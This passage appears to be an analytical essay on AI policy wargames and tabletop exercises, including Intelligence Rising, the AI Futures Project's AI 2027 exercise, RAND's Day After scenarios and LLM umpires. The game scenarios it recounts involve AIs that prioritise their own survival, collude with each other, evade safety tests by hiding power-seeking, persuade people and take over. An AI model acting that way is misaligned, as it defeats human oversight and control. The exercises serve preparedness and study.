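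In these games, no team that was ready to deploy RTAI held it back because of imminent safety concerns. This seems to me the most striking result, because the facilitator explicitly offered the choice in almost every game and many players knew a lot about the risks. It may be partly because the game was nearly over. Unlike a real company that delays for a year, a team that waited on the last turn gave up its chance to win and had no later turn in which to benefit. Players sometimes paused earlier, before anyone had reached AGI, and the facilitators say this often prevented a catastrophe.

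### Players, facilitators and the portrayal of China

The facilitators found that players acting for China took safety at least as seriously as those acting for the United States, and that China had an easier time bringing its companies under state control. They write that over the years they became "more accepting of the notion of China 'winning'" a race, provided that an agreement protected the independence of Western countries.

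I doubt the games should change anyone's mind much on this. Most of the players came from Europe and North America, so the games recorded what mainly Western players imagined China would do. The facilitators noticed that players were more comfortable in Western roles, and that even Americans struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other. The difference over nationalisation came partly from the facilitators' own rulings. When the American team tried to take over a company, the facilitator could require extra rolls to represent opposition in Congress or a lawsuit. That may be realistic, but the facilitators knew it before play began.

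All five conference games took place at meetings of the effective altruism community, whose members worry much more about AI than the general public does. In at least 10 of the 43 games, most players worked in AI development or governance, and in 15 more, most were training to do so. Their background probably made their moves better informed. It also makes the results harder to attribute to ignorance of the risks, and harder to use for predicting what a cabinet of ordinary politicians would do.

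Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it, supplied the evidence and wrote the paper, and they say they pushed the stories in particular directions, both openly and unintentionally. They note that they are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation. They also admit that the game concentrated on giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft and missed the importance of small companies, which in reality built many of the best AI products. They asked other teams to run similar games so that researchers could compare the results, and the AI Futures Project has since built its own.

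### The case for the game as teaching

Most of the objections above matter less if Intelligence Rising is mainly a teaching game, as its designers describe it. A player who loses a six-round lead to one theft may remember to ask about security at work, whether or not thefts are as common as the game suggests. The facilitators say that players came to take large changes from AI more seriously, became humbler about their plans, and better understood why other governments and companies act as they do. Avin and colleagues cite Green and Armstrong's role-play forecasting experiments as support for the method, but those experiments tested predictions of single decisions, not what players learned.

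After each game the facilitator holds a debrief, where hidden facts come out and players can dispute rulings. This lets players separate what they learned from what the facilitator assumed. In the early games, facilitators also used the debrief to warn players that the timeline was deliberately fast. The designers had set AI progress ahead of their own median forecasts, partly because a realistic pace might have required them to imagine the politics of 2050 or later. By 2024 they found, to their chagrin, that the fast timeline had been closer to events than their forecasts.

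Players who left Intelligence Rising expecting rapid AI progress had learned something useful, but the lesson came from an assumption in the game's rules. If AI progress had been slow, they would still have left expecting it to be rapid, and they would have been wrong. Umpires in free Kriegsspiel could pass their own mistakes on to players in the same way.

A proper test would measure what players believed before and after a game, compare them with similar people who had not played, and check months later whether any changes had lasted. The team has collected some of this data. CSER says that players fill in surveys before and after play, and promises papers on the results. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also mention a separate forthcoming study based on surveys and interviews with players. In June 2024 Technology Strategy Roleplay, the charity that runs the game, said in its *Annual Report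 and Unaudited Financial Statements* (2024) that it had yet to formally publish what it had learned from evaluations since 2019. It appears not to have done so since. The claim that the game changes how people think rests on the facilitators' impressions and on early feedback, in which most players said they would like to play again.

### The game since 2023

In 2023 the designers added a policy tree, which reflects newer research on how governments could regulate the most advanced AI. Facilitators had noticed that players in government teams struggled to think of effective regulations, and the policy tree might help with this. It would also give the designers more influence over which regulations players consider. The 43-game study left out every game that used the policy tree, so its findings describe the older version.

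Avin and two others had set up the charity Technology Strategy Roleplay in November 2022 to take over the project. By April 2024 the team had run about 50 games, and the charity had at least eight facilitators, four of them in training. The Charity Commission's register entry, *Technology Strategy Roleplay*, still lists running Intelligence Rising as the charity's main activity. Its income was £306,500 in the year to April 2025, according to the Commission's *Financial history Technology Strategy Roleplay*.

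By March 2025 the company teams could include OpenAI or the Chinese developer DeepSeek, as Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* reported. A full game took four to five hours. Gruetzemacher told Axios that attempts to make it much shorter had failed, and that he wanted to run the game for officials in the Trump administration. The charity also has a newer game, Science 2030, about the next five years of AI in scientific research. *Decision-Making at the Edge*, a session notice from SXSW London, lists Google DeepMind and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency as the charity's partners in presenting the newer game.

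## The AI Futures Project's exercises and other AI games since 2024

The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on scenario planning at OpenAI. Its game is a tabletop exercise, a game usually lasting a few hours in which people in assigned roles discuss and decide what to do as a scenario unfolds. The speed of AI progress in the game comes from a published forecast, whereas in Intelligence Rising it depends on what the players research and on dice rolls.

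### From games to a forecast and back

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story about the next few years. A fictional American company called OpenBrain uses its AI systems to speed up its own research. During 2027 those systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming people at everything. The story has two endings, one in which the race continues and a more hopeful one in which it slows down.

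The AI Futures Project wrote AI 2027 one period at a time until the story reached an ending, then scrapped that draft and repeated the process. According to the front page, about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people informed the result. Elsewhere on the site, the project gives a looser figure of "more than a dozen" exercises with hundreds of participants. Neither page identifies which events in the story came from a game, so a reader cannot trace how the exercises influenced the forecast.

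The scenario also became the setting for the game. The project says it has run the exercise more than 30 times, with players who included AI company researchers, congressional staff and journalists. Play begins in April 2027 of the story, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human and China has stolen a copy. The project starts there because it is the last point in the story that it considers anything close to a robust prediction. It thinks governments are unlikely to intervene much earlier, but will consider extreme moves afterwards.

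Most games end with superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Cyberattacks always occur, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games have escalated to a world war. These outcomes can't confirm *AI 2027*. Earlier games helped shape the scenario, and the scenario now sets the starting position and pace of later games, so they will tend to resemble it whether or not it is right.

### A session with Steven Adler as the AI

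The project publishes little about the rules on its website, and the most useful descriptions come from players. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI who took part in 2025, describes a dozen people around a conference table, with a facilitator from the project. Players in the roles of the US president and the president's chief of staff sat across from him, and a man to his left represented the whole "AI safety ecosystem".

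The other roles included the branches of the US government, China's government and AI companies, Taiwan, NATO, the leading Western AI company, its trailing rivals, the companies' safety teams, and the press and public (Goldman, 2025, *Why this former OpenAI researcher thinks it's time to start gaming out*). The session lasted five hours. Each round took half an hour and covered a few months, with the AI becoming more capable each time according to the scenario's timetable.

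Adler played the AI and began by rolling dice to determine its values. The rolls produced a character that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. The facilitator also rolled dice occasionally when it was unclear what would happen.

The timetable therefore set the AI's capabilities, and dice rolls determined its goals. Players decided how governments and companies reacted, much as players had in RAND's political games of the 1950s. The facilitator judged whether the players' plans worked.

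During the game the organisers added a second AI player, who played a rogue system in the hands of the Chinese government. Adler was most surprised that the biggest struggle for power might be between AI systems rather than between AI and people. He told Goldman that people should monitor the messages AI agents send each other, because agents that can communicate may collude. He also wanted companies to borrow from how security teams handle disloyal employees, by building controls that contain a powerful AI even if it resists, instead of relying on its good intentions.

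The surprise came largely from the casting. The organisers had chosen to add a second AI character, and two AIs with separate players and separate masters were likely to compete. Adler's advice about controls does not depend on that choice, because it comes from cybersecurity and would be just as sensible if the Chinese AI had never joined.

### Two cautious governments

The project also runs variants in which one government takes the dangers of AI more seriously and acts more competently than the organisers expect it would in reality. One person has described playing two of them.

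In the first, the United States was the cautious power and led an international agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won easily. In the second, called "Optimal China", China was the cautious power, the other players behaved roughly as they would expect the real actors to, and the AIs won easily.

The player explains this by the two countries' bargaining positions. If the United States refuses a deal, it can carry on and probably win the race, at some risk of losing control of the AI. China expects to lose that race, so it will accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the benefits. When China proposes the pause, it has little to offer an American government that is ahead and unworried. In the game, it could not persuade Brazil, an economic partner, to back its proposal, because Brazil was afraid to oppose the United States. China also had little time, since play started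 about nine months before superintelligence. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively.

Two games are too few to show that an American-led pause works and a Chinese-led one fails. If each game were a coin toss and it made no difference which power was cautious, this pair of results would come up one time in four. The games also differed in the AI's goals, which the AI player draws at random. In the Chinese game, the player drew a character that badly wanted power, within some ethical limits. An AI less eager for power might not have tried to take over.

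The games are more useful as a source of arguments that people can check without playing. One is the claim about bargaining, and whether it holds depends on the real interests of the two governments. Another is about safety testing. In the Chinese game, the American companies' tests missed the AI's tendency to seek power because they mainly looked for obvious misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided anyway. A company can check whether its own tests have the same gap.

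### Objections to the exercise

Critics of *AI 2027* told the project that its timeline was too fast and underestimated limits on hardware, energy and regulation. If the exercise takes its pace from the forecast, it has the same problem, because players cannot change that pace much. When Goldman raised the criticism, Adler acknowledged that prediction is hard but called the project's research the best available. He said the world should be ready in case the scenario happens.

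*AI 2027* describes its forecast as much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it, and the exercise takes place entirely in the later period. It also says that the progress it assigns to 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster, so that year's progress could take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. Five years would give governments time to hold elections and negotiate a treaty, while ten weeks would give a player only one move if each round lasts a few months.

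In November 2025 the AI Futures Project added a note saying that its forecasters do not know when AGI will arrive. At publication, they had considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median estimates were somewhat later. The project has offered sceptics bets. In one, it wins $100 if an AI reaches its "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028, and pays $100 otherwise. Winning would support the general direction of the forecast but not the date in the exercise, which has that AI working by April 2027.

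*Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, objects less to the scenario's speed than to the lead it gives OpenBrain, its fictional top company. The scenario puts OpenBrain's competitors three to nine months behind, while MIRI's commentary holds that the real leading companies are much closer together and expects fiercer competition. The project says it invented OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real company, but that doesn't explain the size of the lead. The lead matters in play because Adler's session had one role for the leading Western company and another for all the trailing ones. If one company is far ahead, a president can deal with a single chief executive, which is easier than restraining four.

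Nobody can properly play an AI smarter than any human, and Adler admits that a real superintelligence would have made better plans than his. That suggests the game understates the danger, but it can also overstate it. In the game with the cautious China, the AIs gained much of their influence by persuading people, and the player who described it was not sure that real AIs would be so persuasive. If a player cannot think of a superhuman argument, someone has to rule that the AI made one and that it worked.

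In Adler's game, the facilitator came from the team that wrote the forecast. A facilitator who expects AI to advance quickly and governments to be slow may rule accordingly without noticing. The project lets other people run the exercise and has offered $2,500 for good alternative scenarios. An outside facilitator would bring different instincts, but someone would also have to replace the timetable for the game to test a different view of the future.

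### RAND's Day After exercises

RAND's current AI exercises avoid most of these problems because they require much less of players. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour format for 10 to 16 people, who need no preparation. In the four sessions it reports, participants played members of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. The facilitator played the National Security Advisor. The report names RAND's older "Day After" method as its model and does not cite RAND's games of the 1950s.

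The sessions used a scenario called Robot Insurgency, set 12 to 18 months in the future. In the first of two turns, a cyberattack of unknown origin hits vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. The committee discusses what to recommend. In the second turn, a week later, the committee learns that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and are taking over factories.

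RAND ran this scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US officials and 33 were analysts at RAND or elsewhere. Only officials took part in the last session.

All four groups worried about who was behind the attack, which the scenario almost guaranteed by withholding the culprit in the first turn and inviting players to discuss who it was. They said the right response depended on the culprit. If China had done it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to move quickly to deter China around Taiwan, but if a rogue AI had done it, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. The United States could hardly do both at once, so participants looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating suspect data centres. They also asked for officials to set up a channel to Beijing before any crisis.

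The second turn of RAND's exercise is written in advance, so nobody has to decide whether a player's action succeeds, which makes it barely a wargame. The fixed script makes the exercise easy to repeat and lets RAND compare groups that faced nearly the same crisis, but it cannot show whether any response would have worked. For example, some participants suggested using electromagnetic pulse weapons against the rogue agents, and no umpire had to rule on whether these would stop the agents or only black out a city.

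Girven, one of the RAND researchers behind the series, describes its aim as preparedness rather than prediction. A list of things officials wished they had is a reasonable product for that purpose, even if some of them would turn out to be useless. RAND plans to rerun the scenario with some of those items supplied, such as a tool for tracing the attack quickly. If groups with the tool chose differently from groups without it, that would be some evidence of how it affects decisions.

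Other scenarios in the series follow the same pattern. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of Two Moonshots, in which China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year. An American company then says it has crossed the threshold and asks for government support. Participants who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured aggressive action, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. The exercise showed why participants disagreed, but it could not establish whether the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage.

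*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these reports, covers ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants' top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. The three reports cover 20 runs, although RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports hundreds of simulations in total.

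### Language models as players and umpires

AI games have also spread beyond people who work on AI. In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal movement played one in Warsaw. According to *AGI animals wargame*, moves by the great powers and shocks to the food supply repeatedly overrode the players' efforts to help animals. Each new group needs someone to run its game, and competent umpires are still scarce, as Meckel complained they were in the 1870s.

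The entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix tried out The Endgame in Berkeley in 2026, with about 40 players and three rounds. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, by a game designer who played it, explains that a company could announce a new model subject only to the game master's discretion. Players representing the public launched a coup against the US government, and the game ended with the coup's outcome unresolved. A commenter who had also played the AI Futures exercise thought the Berkeley game taught about as much in an hour and a half as the other had in more than six hours. The commenter felt that the game master's hurried rulings limited how far players could trust the results of both games.

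The AI Futures Project hopes to make an online version that needs no facilitator. *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* appealed for a developer and set an eventual goal of millions of players. Language models could play the other characters, so one person at home could act as president. But a model playing China could determine only China's choices, such as whether to accept a treaty. The game would still need a way to determine whether a missile strike destroys a data centre, and the appeal mentions only "various game elements".

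George Mason University's National Security Institute tested ChatGPT as an adversary in November 2025. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports that the model played Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and other senior military representatives. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform under naval escort had anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard, and five turns covered about 24 hours of the crisis. The institute's prompt assigned weights to Russia's institutions, with Putin's regime weighted most heavily, and penalised escalation. The model had to combine these factors into one national decision per turn.

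The model played coherently. When Norway tried to board the platform, it sent armed coast guard vessels, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and staged footage that made Norway look like the aggressor. The response split the NATO players between those who wanted to keep pushing and those who feared losing the argument in public.

Experts on Russia found the model too reasonable. It never made a nuclear threat or did anything out of proportion, and it increased the pressure in small steps, sometimes regardless of what NATO did. It once proposed a UN conference on the Arctic environment that served no apparent Russian purpose. Wolfe attributes the caution partly to the escalation penalty and partly to the measured, consensus-minded text that models tend to produce. The prompt also left out Putin's willingness to take risks. Players struggled to work out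 Russia's intentions because the model described what its moves achieved but not why it chose them.

No human team played Russia in the same crisis, so the game does not show whether the model did better or worse than the experts it might replace. The game also used an off-the-shelf model that was already dated, and the best models of late 2026 might do much better with a fuller prompt.

In-Q-Tel, a firm that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, built a more ambitious system, Snow Globe, to run games in which players can try anything. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024), which introduced the system, says that people, AI or both together can handle any stage, from writing the scenario to analysing the result. In April 2025, the CIA and In-Q-Tel used it for a game in which six human players each had an AI assistant with a set temperament, such as "Pacifist"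 or "Aggressor".

Players gave it an average rating of 4.25 out of 5, according to *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025), and three-quarters of those surveyed thought their assistant had helped them or their team. Probably only four of the six players answered, since three-quarters of six is not a whole number. All the respondents said their assistant "seemed accurate", which is an impression rather than a check of its facts. In earlier testing, a small model called Mistral 7B had often drifted towards diplomacy even when its assigned character should not have.

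Brennan and colleagues argue that a model's tendency to invent things, a serious fault elsewhere, is an advantage in a wargame, because an umpire has to make up results that nobody planned but that fit the story. Human umpires do this too, but Verdy's ideal umpire drew on experience of war, and players could ask him for his reasons. A model can produce a plausible result with no such experience and no reasons to give. The April game tested assistants, so it gives no evidence about how well a model would adjudicate.

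Some games now need no human players. *AGI multi agent alignment simulation* describes a race among four AI companies in which each company's own model plays that company. A jury system judges their behaviour and updates the game world once a year. People can repeat such a game far more often than one with human players, but every run uses the same models, so agreement between runs may only reflect the models' biases.

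Language models could ease the shortage of umpires, because one model can run many games at once. But a model biased towards diplomacy would skew all of those games in the same direction, whereas a human umpire who overrates bayonet attacks affects only one room. A developer can check for bias by giving the model the same order a thousand times, then correct its rulings, much as Livermore corrected the German casualty tables against records of real wars. A developer could find similar records for naval blockades or export bans, but not for a superintelligence trying to take control.
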